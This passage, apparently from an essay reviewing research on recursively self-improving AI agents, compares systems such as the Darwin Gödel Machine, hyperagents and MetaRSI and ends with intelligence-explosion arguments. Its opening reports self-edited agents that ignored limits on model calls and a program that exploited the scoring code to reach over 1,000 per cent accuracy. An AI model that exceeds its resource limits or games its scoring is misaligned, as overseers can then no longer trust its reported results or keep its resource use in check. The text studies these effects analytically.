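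The meta-utility also rewarded some unwanted changes. When the software didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, versions that ignored the limits scored better, and the improver selected them. In another case, a program returned its answers in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code calculated its accuracy as over 1,000 per cent. EURISKO's H59 had raised its own worth in a similar way.

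### An archive of coding agents

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil the rounds that follow. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of agents instead. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive, has it produce an altered copy of itself, and tests the copy on programming problems. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

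The choice of parents favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Every agent that still makes mistakes keeps some chance of selection, so the search can return to a version that looked poor at first.

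To start a self-edit, a separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer, and the parent then carries out the request on its own code. People wrote the instructions the separate model follows, and the agents can't change them.

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, and on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks tried, up from 20.0 for the first agent. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The gain on the full Polyglot set was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, probably in part because the system had picked its best agent using scores on the sample. The agents had learned to view and replace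 selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them.

Some of these changes also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, it scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench with the first scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the best one. On Polyglot, however, its score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. How much a scaffold helps depends on what the model already does well.

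### Does better coding mean better self-editing?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself, since that is a programming task too. If so, testing the base learner also tests the improver, so the system can select for gains at level 2 without measuring them separately.

They ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
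|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the first agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench before its progress tapered off. Letting new agents do the editing added another 11 points. In the complete system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made all the edits. This is more direct evidence that the later editors were more reliable.

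The complete system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the version with the fixed improver, partly because better agents tend to use the model more. With another $12,000, the fixed improver could have tried many more edits, although its early slowdown suggests they might not have helped much. Removing the archive eliminated almost the entire gain, so the archive mattered more than self-editing in this comparison.

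Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption by comparing each agent's score in finished runs with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The two were weakly to moderately correlated, and high-scoring agents often had weak descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In runs of SICA, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27 respectively.

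These correlations reflect more than editing skill. Children inherit their parent's tools, so a high-scoring agent should have high-scoring descendants even if it edits badly, which makes the weak correlations more striking. But each agent was tested on a limited number of tasks, which makes the scores noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. Agents with more descendants also have more chances to produce a very good one.

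### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade-metaproductivity* is the score we should expect from the best agent in its clade at the end of the search. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

estimate = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks tried by the whole clade.

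Suppose agent A has solved 6 tasks out of 10, and each of its two children has solved 3 out of 10. Agent B has solved only 4 out of 10, but its two children have solved 6 and 7. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 12/30 = 0.40 for A and 17/30 = 0.57 for B. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A, while one guided by this estimate would favour B.

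The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random value from the plausible range for each clade and expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. It doesn't always choose the highest estimate, because an estimate based on a few tasks may be wrong. It also separates editing from testing, so it can stop testing a new agent after a few failures and return to an older one. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away.

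Its estimates had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score on the two benchmarks, after Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for the older methods. The estimate also has an advantage over an agent's own score because it uses results from existing descendants, but it is less useful for a new agent that has none.

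All three systems then started from the same agent and had up to 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Polyglot (%) | Processor hours, SWE-bench | Processor hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 | Stopped by errors | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 | 517 | 347 |

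The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. The saving in processor time is clearer, though part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel. A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent was tested on a related set, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out tasks that also appear in Verified. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for its ancestor and 39.6 for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, using the same model.

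Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of clade-metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions in a simplified setting. In that setting, only the final agent's score counts, tests can be repeated, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. The measure counts an edit's benefits even when they appear only generations later. But people designed the measure, and the agents can't change it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage over its predecessor therefore comes from a better fixed rule for choosing parents, so it doesn't show what self-editing adds.

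### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress at level 2 depends on the task being similar to self-editing. There is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at changing code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed *hyperagents* to avoid this dependence. A hyperagent is one program with a part that does the tasks and a part that edits programs, and the editing part can rewrite both. The editing part also replaces the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed diagnosis step, so the agent can change how it looks for improvements.

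Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the first version simple. The task part calls the model once and returns its answer. The editing part is given the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls. In the main experiments, everything outside the agent's code stays fixed.

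The system worked on two problems in the same run. One was to predict from a paper's full text whether a machine-learning conference had accepted it. The other was to write a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forwards, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

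| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Same system, improver fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Same system, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
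| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the same system with a fixed improver on both problems. Their lead over the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either. But the two systems' robots behaved differently. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the customized system's rewards often only made it stand.

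On Polyglot, hyperagents did no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the sample and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full set, while the older system finished at 0.380 and 0.307. People had designed the older system's diagnosis step for this kind of task, so there was less to gain from making that step editable.

### How much of the gain is real?

The paper-review scores exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored 0.0 because of its answer format, and guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. One later version accepted 99 per cent of papers and was right 49 per cent of the time. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from fixing the format, with perhaps 0.2 from better judgement. Under the scoring rules, an agent that failed the first few tests on either problem also got zero for the remaining training tasks on both problems.

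Even so, the fixed improver had 100 rounds to correct the format, and in most runs it failed to produce a useful reviewer. The editable improver usually succeeded, so it had become better at finding changes. But the fixed improver was very basic. The hand-customized system, whose diagnosis step people had adapted to the new tasks, reached 0.590. Self-editing could make up for a poor starting improver, but the evidence that it beats a good human design is weak. The same doubt applies to Lange and colleagues' self-replacing evolution strategy.

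The agents' edits show what a better improver might include. The agents added a record of scores from earlier versions and a memory for conclusions about them. In one entry, an agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. Agents also instructed the improver to attempt large changes when more than five rounds remained and only careful ones near the end, and they added a check for whether the reviewer was giving nearly everyone the same answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit such features with the gains, although they did not remove them one by one to measure their effects.

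### Testing the improver on an unfamiliar task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure a frozen improver by its *improvement@k*. The improver generates up to *k* new versions of a starting task agent, and the researchers choose the best one on a set of validation tasks. They then compare test scores:

improvement@*k* = score of the best version − score of the starting agent.

If a task agent starts at 0.20 and the best of 50 new versions scores 0.45, the improver's improvement@50 is 0.25. The improver is frozen during the test, so this figure doesn't include gains from the improver itself getting better.

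The researchers took hyperagents that had worked on paper review and robot rewards and tested them on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. From each of five runs, they chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most on average, weighting each generation 0.6 times as much as the one before. They then transferred that agent's improver, its task agent, both or neither.

| Parts transferred | Median improvement@50 | Results of the five runs |
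|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

This is good evidence of a gain at level 2. With the same starting task agent and number of attempts, the worst result from a transferred improver was far better than the best result from the original improver. The transferred improver had never worked on mathematics grading, so it must have learned something general about improving agents. Improvers from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement@50 of 0.0 on the same task, so the customizations people made for the earlier tasks did not carry over.

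The size of the gain is less certain. The starting graders again scored zero because they gave answers in the wrong format or had learned a different task. An agent estimated in its notes that the two most common of the four possible grades each made up about 35 per cent of cases, so always giving one of them would score roughly 0.35. The original improver also reached 0.56 in one run when it started from a transferred task agent, which suggests that its main difficulty was producing a working grader at all. An improvement from 0.35 to 0.63 would be a fairer measure of how much the new improver increased the grader's ability to judge mathematics.

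The 50 attempts could also use different amounts of computation. An evolved improver can call the model more often within one attempt, up to a time limit, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not hold computation equal across the methods. An improver that used less computation per attempt might have caught up if it had been allowed more attempts.

### Do the gains build on one another?

A better improver could give a one-time head start, or it could keep producing still better improvers. To test for the second effect, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents continue editing themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. This was the test that ended at 0.640, against 0.610 for hyperagents starting from scratch. The hyperagents starting from scratch improved more slowly at first but nearly caught up.

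The frozen improvers had reached a median of 0.630 in 50 rounds. Unfreezing them and allowing four times as many rounds added only 0.010. The tests were too small to rule out a larger gain, and the task may have left little room for one, since a grader designed by people scored 0.670. A transferred improver that started from that grader raised its score to 0.700 in 200 rounds. On the full set of grading problems, the new grader was right 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the original.

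In a smaller experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, they soon came up with versions of a well-known method that favours high scores but gives a bonus to agents with few children. With these rules, the average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was significant. Letting the agents edit this rule did not produce a better one than the researchers had written.

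Progress in all these settings levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement. Improvement@50 compares an early improver with a later one, which can show that the improver got better. To show acceleration, they would need to measure a series of improvers from the same run and find that each took less time, or made a larger advance, than the one before.

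## How much does one more level add when its share is measured?

Besides the hyperagent experiments, several studies in 2026 ran the same system with and without a level of improvement. They often used agents that store what they have learned in *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can open when a task seems to need them. Instructions for improving skills can themselves be a skill, so an agent that edits skills can also edit how it edits them.

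### A procedure that edits itself

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the instructions for improving skills a *meta-skill*. An agent following the meta-skill studies what went wrong when another agent used a task skill, then writes one or two new versions. It tests them, sends each to a reviewer that can't see the agent's reasoning, and chooses which version to build on. Both agents run on the same language model, GPT-6 Luna. People wrote the first meta-skill. At level 1, the agent applies it to task skills, and at level 2, the agent applies the same procedure to the meta-skill itself.

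A meta-skill's score is the average amount by which it improves a set of task skills:

meta score = average of (score of the improved skill − score of the starting skill).

STOP's meta-utility averaged the final scores instead. The agent could try up to four new versions of the meta-skill. It could change any part of the procedure, including the review, except the scoring.

Tao and colleagues then used the original and the improved meta-skill to produce skills for 83 tasks in eight fields, with five attempts at each task. The agent passed 45.5 per cent of its attempts without skills, 55.9 per cent with skills from the original meta-skill, and 60.7 per cent with skills from the improved one. Level 1 therefore added 10.4 points and level 2 another 4.8. Level 1 removed 19 per cent of the failures and level 2 removed 11 per cent of the rest, so having fewer failures left to fix doesn't explain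 level 2's smaller gain.

Level 2 added 20 passes in 415 attempts. Software, media and mathematics gained 24 between them, and the other five fields lost 4 overall. If we treat all the attempts as independent, the standard error of the 4.8-point gain is about 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of it. This estimate is rough because both versions faced the same tasks and the five attempts at each task shared a skill. The researchers give no error bars and describe a single run in which the meta-skill improved itself. They also tried another language model and another agent program, but not with level 2 switched off.

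There is clearer evidence that level 2 changed how the agent worked. The original meta-skill told the agent to accept a new version that tied with the old one if its change addressed a known failure. On a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, the agent accepted two new versions in a row even though the same failure kept appearing. It then rewrote the rule to require evidence from the test run that the failure was going away. The meta score rose from 0.55 to 0.83, although this was measured on the tasks the agent had used to find the problem. Across the 83 tasks, the agent accepted 54 per cent of tied new versions under the improved meta-skill and 83 per cent under the original.

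### What the second level costs

Improving the meta-skill took about 98 million tokens, as many as improving eleven task skills. Spread over the 83 tasks, those tokens added 13 to 14 per cent to the number used for each. A comparison with equal token budgets would use them at level 1 instead, to try more versions of each task skill. Tao and colleagues did not run this comparison, but another of their experiments helps to estimate the result.

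They varied how many new versions the agent could try on some tasks where skills had helped a lot. The pass rate rose from 47.5 per cent with one version to 82.5 per cent with eight, an average of about 12 points for each doubling. An extra 13 or 14 per cent is less than a fifth of a doubling, so it might add about 2 points on these tasks and fewer on the whole set. Level 2 would probably keep at least half of its 4.8 points.

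With only eleven tasks, the tokens used for level 2 would be enough to double the budget for every task skill, which might well bring a larger gain than level 2 does. As in Lipman's gamble, whether a higher level is worth adding depends on how many tasks will use its results.

### When the second gain is as large as the first

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern. They built on the idea behind Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves prompts together with the prompts that alter them. Their system divides improvement among five agents, all running on the same frozen model with 31 billion weights. One diagnoses a failure, one looks up similar cases, one decides how many new versions to try, one proposes edits and one carries them out. Each follows its own instruction file. The agents edit the task skill every round and their own five files every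 second round.

The table shows accuracy on questions about documents (OfficeQA), questions that require searching for information (SealQA) and household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld).

| Test | Hand-written skill (%) | With level 1 (%) | With level 2 (%) | Failures removed by level 1 | Remaining failures removed by level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 36.1 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 20% | 12% |
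| SealQA | 29.4 | 37.2 | 45.3 | 11% | 13% |
| ALFWorld | 90.4 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 20% | 25% |

The second gain is half the first on OfficeQA, slightly larger on SealQA and the same size on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld result is weak evidence, because the model solved 92.3 per cent of the tasks without any skill and each gain is only one task in 52.

The version without level 2 was also limited to one edit per round, instead of up to three, and could not borrow ideas from other branches of the search. Some of the 6-to-8-point difference on the question-answering tests may come from those restrictions rather than from the loss of level 2.

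Two other results cast more doubt on the gains. When Wang and colleagues kept level 2 and removed only the borrowing between branches, the OfficeQA score fell to 39.8 per cent, nine points lower than the version with neither borrowing nor level 2. They also ran the full system for six rounds instead of five, with three updates to its method instead of two. OfficeQA accuracy was 48.9 per cent, the same as the score without level 2, and accuracy on the other two tests fell by 1 to 4 points. Either the third update did harm or the scores vary by several points from run to run. The researchers report only one figure for each setting, so we can't tell which.

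In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) report a second gain much larger than the first. Their base learner is a small language model in training. At level 1, a large language model changes one or more of the small model's training settings, trains it for five minutes and keeps the change if the small model predicts new text better. At level 2, the same large model reads the code that runs this search and writes new code to change how the search works. Every run allowed 30 changes to the training settings.

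The table shows how much the error fell in each run, measured in bits per byte of text. The error started at about 1.1.

| Setup | Reduction in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 |
| With advice on which settings to try | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 |
| With advice and new search code | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 |
| With new search code but no advice | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 |

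At face value, advice and new search code together added 0.036, four times level 1's gain of 0.009. Almost all of this came from discovering that the small model was processing too much text before each change to its weights, and that a smaller batch let it make more changes in five minutes. With level 1 alone, the large model tried a bigger batch, which failed, and then kept proposing the same two changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. In the third setup, new code that blocked recent proposals or forced the search to vary other settings seems to have stopped this repetition. But a person could probably have achieved the same gain by suggesting a smaller batch, so its size mostly reflects how badly the first search was stuck.

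The fourth setup weakens even this conclusion. Qu and Lu report that the system never successfully applied the new search code in that setup, yet two of the three runs still found the smaller batch, the same number as in the third setup. The discovery may therefore depend largely on luck, and Qu and Lu say that a reliable estimate would need at least ten runs per setup. The extra time is a smaller concern, since writing the code took about six minutes per run, compared with 150 minutes of training.

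### A system with three levels

None of these experiments adds a separate third level. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one, called MetaRSI. Level 1 has three *operators*. One writes training examples based on the model's own attempts at tasks, one edits the scaffold, and one retrains the model. At level 2, a scheduler decides which operator to run next and can order changes to an operator's instructions. At level 3, the top level, a meta agent reads the record of a complete improvement run, called a *term*, and rewrites the scheduler's instructions for the next one. Nothing rewrites the meta agent.

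The scheduler matters because one change can make the evidence for another out of date. Suppose an agent often fails to test its work, and the first operator writes training examples to correct this. If a scaffold edit then fixes the problem, the examples no longer match how the agent behaves. MetaRSI therefore has to collect new examples after a scaffold edit before it can retrain the model.

Tan and colleagues used unusually careful controls. The same open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was used in every role, so no gain could come from a stronger teacher. Every setup started from the same system and had the same limits on tokens, processor time and test queries. No level could alter the final tests, which covered programming, science and mathematics. Each result was an average over five runs.

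The unimproved system averaged 40.0 per cent on the four tests. In the first term, the best single operator raised this by 6.6 points. Running all three operators raised it by 7.3 points in an order chosen by people and by 4.5 in a random allowed order. The scheduler raised it by 10.9 points, so level 2 added 3.6 points over the best fixed design.

The meta agent acts only after the first term, so the researchers tested it in the second. They took the system that the first term had produced and improved it twice, once with the original improver and once with the version the meta agent had updated. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2. This is close to the test Zhou and colleagues ask for.

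| Level added | Gain without it | Gain with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operators in a fixed order, first term | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | – |
| 2: scheduler, first term | 7.3 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 1.49 |
| 3: meta agent, second term | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 1.47 |

The gains in points shrink with each level, but levels 2 and 3 multiply the gain by almost the same factor. The ratio may be the fairer measure because there was less room to improve in the second term.

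This is the best available evidence on a third level in a system built on a language model, since HADA's developers never ran it without its level 3 agent. But the 2.3 points are uncertain. Tan and colleagues report averages over five runs but not how much the runs differed. They also count the meta agent's budget separately, so the system with level 3 used more resources in total. It isn't clear whether the original improver kept the scheduler's changes to its operators from the first term. If it didn't, some of the 2.3 points are due to level 2.

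*Skill∞* provides a little evidence on the same question. After the first successful change to the meta-skill, the agent used the new version to try to improve the meta-skill again, which tested whether the new version was better at improving procedures. The next version only tied, and two more attempts produced nothing better. But by then the skill for the 3D scene had reached a perfect score, so there was less left to improve, and this sequence happened only once.

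### Smaller gains in every term

Tan and colleagues ran both versions of MetaRSI for five terms. The gain per term fell from 4.9 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth without the meta agent, and from 7.2 to 1.4 with it. The total gain was 20.7 points without the meta agent and 26.2 with it.

These falling gains come from repeating the same three levels, or the same two, each term. The gain from level 3 is the difference between the two versions, which grew every term, from 2.3 points after the second to 5.5 after the fifth. The meta agent seems to have raised the system's limit, rather than only bringing the system to the same limit sooner. If the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, the totals would level off at about 28 points with the meta agent and 21.5 without it.

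The 100 per cent limit on scores can't explain the slowdown. With the meta agent, the system removed 15 per cent of its remaining failures in the second term and only 4 per cent in the fifth, when its average score was still about 65 per cent.

Other results look more like ceiling effects. Tan and colleagues also had six leading models improve their own scaffolds on a set of programming and command-line tasks. The average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 per cent over three terms, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The top four models finished within 1.1 points of one another, at around 94 per cent, and gains generally fell fastest for the models that started highest. The tests may have had few tasks left that any of the models could learn to solve.

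In *Skill∞*, the agent solved 33 of the 83 tasks at least four times in five without a skill. But on the other 50, it failed 59 per cent of its attempts even with both levels switched on, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain why level 2 added less than level 1. Tao and colleagues also used a test with no upper limit, in which the agent rewrote programs for graphics processors to make them faster. Its programs averaged 1.62 times the original speed, compared with 1.02 without a skill. They do not report a run without level 2, which would have been especially useful here.

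Gains may also shrink at higher levels because the lower levels leave less room for improvement. With the meta agent, MetaRSI's scheduler missed 8.2 per cent of the gain that the best allowed order of operators would have brought, down from 16.5 per cent without it. A level 4 that improved the meta agent could recover at most that 8.2 per cent by choosing better orders. To gain more, it would have to improve something else, such as the operators' instructions.

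### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

Tan and colleagues explain the slowdown by arguing that MetaRSI can only rearrange what its model already knows. The first operator turns the model's successful attempts into training examples, retraining makes those successes more reliable, and scaffold edits help the model use its abilities. But the model can't write a correct example that teaches something it doesn't know. Having it solve the problem again to check the example doesn't help, because both attempts rely on the same knowledge. The researchers call such a loop a *closed amplifier* and propose as a law that every real gain in capability must come from outside the loop.

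The falling gains fit this explanation, but gains would also fall if the system had exhausted what three fixed operators could do on a fixed budget. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by giving one system new information partway through and comparing it with another that received none.

MetaRSI's loop was also not completely closed, since the model received test results showing which of its attempts had succeeded. Tan and colleagues count such results as outside information, along with documents, measurements and advice from people. Counting them this way makes the law easier to defend but much weaker. OOPS, for example, solved the Towers of Hanoi with little more than a way to check its answers. A loop with a reliable checker can therefore go well beyond what its model could do at the start.

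The law doesn't determine how much each level adds either. If all the levels draw on the same knowledge, they share a limit, but a better scheduler can still get much closer to it than a poor one.

### Replacing the improver

If different improvers achieve similar results, a level that improves them can add little. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing one improver with another. Its system, Recuris, leaves the language model unchanged and improves the memory around it. The memory includes skills, a record of progress on the current task, rules for when to open a skill, and checks on whether each step worked. An improver reads the agent's failures on 16 customer-service tasks and edits the memory. The researchers then measured the agent's success on 86 other tasks, with four attempts at each.

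Yu and colleagues built one improver on Claude Code and another from scratch on a different agent program, DeepSeek Harness. The success rate started at 54.1 per cent. The first improver raised it by 11.9 points and the second by 10.5. The difference of 1.5 points was well within the noise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 7.9-point lead for the first to a 4.7-point lead for the second. The two improvers also made similar repairs. Both added a record of whether the customer had authorised a request, a check before the agent took an action, and skills that discouraged it from escalating cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that what an improver learns depends on the failures it encounters, not on how it was built.

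This is evidence against a large gain from level 2 but not against a moderate one, because the confidence interval includes a difference as large as the 4.8 points in *Skill∞*. Yu and colleagues also gave both improvers the same method for locating faults, the same kinds of permitted edit and the same rule for accepting changes. In *Skill∞*, the successful change at level 2 was to the rule for choosing between versions, which Yu and colleagues held fixed.

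Their experiments also show how a fault can look like a diminishing return. In one run, the total gain fell from 10.8 points after the second round to 3.8 after the fourth. The agent had not opened the fourth-round memory on any of the 86 tasks because the improver had broken the connection to it, so the low score did not measure whether the new skills were useful. Qu and Lu had a similar problem in a preliminary run, when a bug silently kept all their new search code from running. Anyone measuring the gain from a level therefore needs to confirm that the system used what the level produced.

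The quality of the first improver may explain much of the variation between these studies. Replacing the very basic improver in the hyperagent experiments brought a large gain. Qu and Lu's first search was stuck on two proposals, and escaping them brought several times its original gain. Tao and colleagues started with a detailed human-written procedure, and level 2 added about half as much as level 1. Yu and colleagues compared two competent improvers and found no clear difference. If so, a level 3 would add little once level 2 works well, but could add a lot if level 2 were poor.

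## Do shrinking gains per level rule out an intelligence explosion?

Good's 1965 argument requires only one level of improvement. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The machine is both the base learner and the improver. It designs a successor that does the same job better, and nobody has to build a level 2 or 3 above it.

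An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require many levels of learning to learn, and having many levels doesn't guarantee one. Ten levels with a fixed top can all help a little without speeding up the whole system much, while a single level can cause an explosion if its output makes it better at producing more output. Feeding the output back isn't enough either, since the self-compiling compiler did that and improved only once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it may not if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of something it needs. The argument for an explosion depends on how much each improvement adds to the ability to make the next one.

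### A loop with one level

Write *R* for all the research a system has done so far and *C* for its capability, measured as the research it does per unit of time. Suppose that

*C* = *R*ʳ, so that d*R*/d*t* = *R*ʳ.

The exponent *r* is the number of times capability doubles when total research doubles once. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple before capability doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the system four times as capable. Starting from *R* = 1, total research grows as follows:

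*r* = 0.5: *R* = (1 + *t*/2)²

*r* = 1: *R* = eᵗ

*r* = 2: *R* = 1/(1 − *t*)

The last formula reaches infinity at *t* = 1. No real machine can do that, so the formula must fail before then, but a great deal could happen first. The table shows how long each doubling of total research takes.

| Total research | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
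| From 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| From 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below. Even when *r* is 0.5, the system never stops improving, because its capability is 1 + *t*/2, which grows at a constant rate.

The gain from a level is a different quantity from *r*. Suppose a second level makes research 1.5 times as fast, a third makes it another 1.1 times as fast, and a fourth does nothing. Together, these shrinking gains make research 1.65 times as fast but don't change *r*. If *r* is 2, the formula now reaches infinity at *t* = 0.61 instead of 1. If *r* is 0.5, total research grows as (1 + 0.825*t*)², which is faster than before, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. So small gains from higher levels can't rule out an explosion, and even a large gain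 can't cause one if it only multiplies the speed.

A higher level would matter more if it raised *r* itself, for example by finding research methods that keep working as problems get harder. For *r* below 1, total research eventually grows as *t*^(1/(1 − *r*)), which is *t*² for *r* = 0.5 and *t*⁴ for *r* = 0.75. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, fitness grew as *t*ⁿ with a stack of *n* orders. So a single loop with *r* = 0.75 grows about as fast in the long run as a stack of four orders, and a loop with *r* = 1 outgrows any finite stack.

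But *r* need not stay constant. EURISKO could apply its heuristics to its heuristics and still stopped making progress, and MetaRSI's gains fell from term to term. Both loops behaved as if *r* were well below 1, or as if it fell as the easy improvements ran out.

### Engelbart's plan

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had planned since the early 1960s to improve the means of improvement. His team would build tools for intellectual work and use them to build the next tools. He later divided an organisation's activities into its ordinary work (A), improving how it does that work (B), and improving how it improves (C). In the terms used here, B is level 1 and C is level 2.

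In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this plan on a shared blog, and they and colleagues later published the debate as a book. Hanson doubted that better tools for making tools would give one project a runaway lead. Engelbart looked like a good test because he had the idea, a capable team and working tools, but he gained no such lead. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations that spread through the economy as people trade and copy them.

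Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The mouse made people more productive, but not much better at finding further ways to raise productivity, because most inventing goes on in the inventor's head, which the mouse does not change. Suppose handling the computer takes up a tenth of an inventor's time. A tool that reduced this to nothing would speed up inventing by only 11 per cent, and the next such tool could not save any more time.

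One reader of the debate thought that Engelbart had more or less succeeded, because engineers need the current generation of processors to lay out a new one with two billion transistors, so computers do help to make better computers. If so, this improvement took place across a whole industry over decades, which fits Hanson's view of how progress spreads. It counts less against Yudkowsky's view than it seems to, because people still did the thinking throughout. An AI that does research would do some of that thinking itself, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement is over how much difference that would make.

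In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more mental work a system can do after putting its existing work into faster hardware or better algorithms. He notes that people had proposed several formulas for sudden speedups in economic growth but had hardly tried to treat Good's thesis formally. He looks for evidence about these returns in human evolution, computer chess and the steady improvement of chips, and asks each side to write down the curve it believes in so that some can be ruled out using historical evidence. The exponent *r* describes about the simplest such curve.

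### Two sceptics

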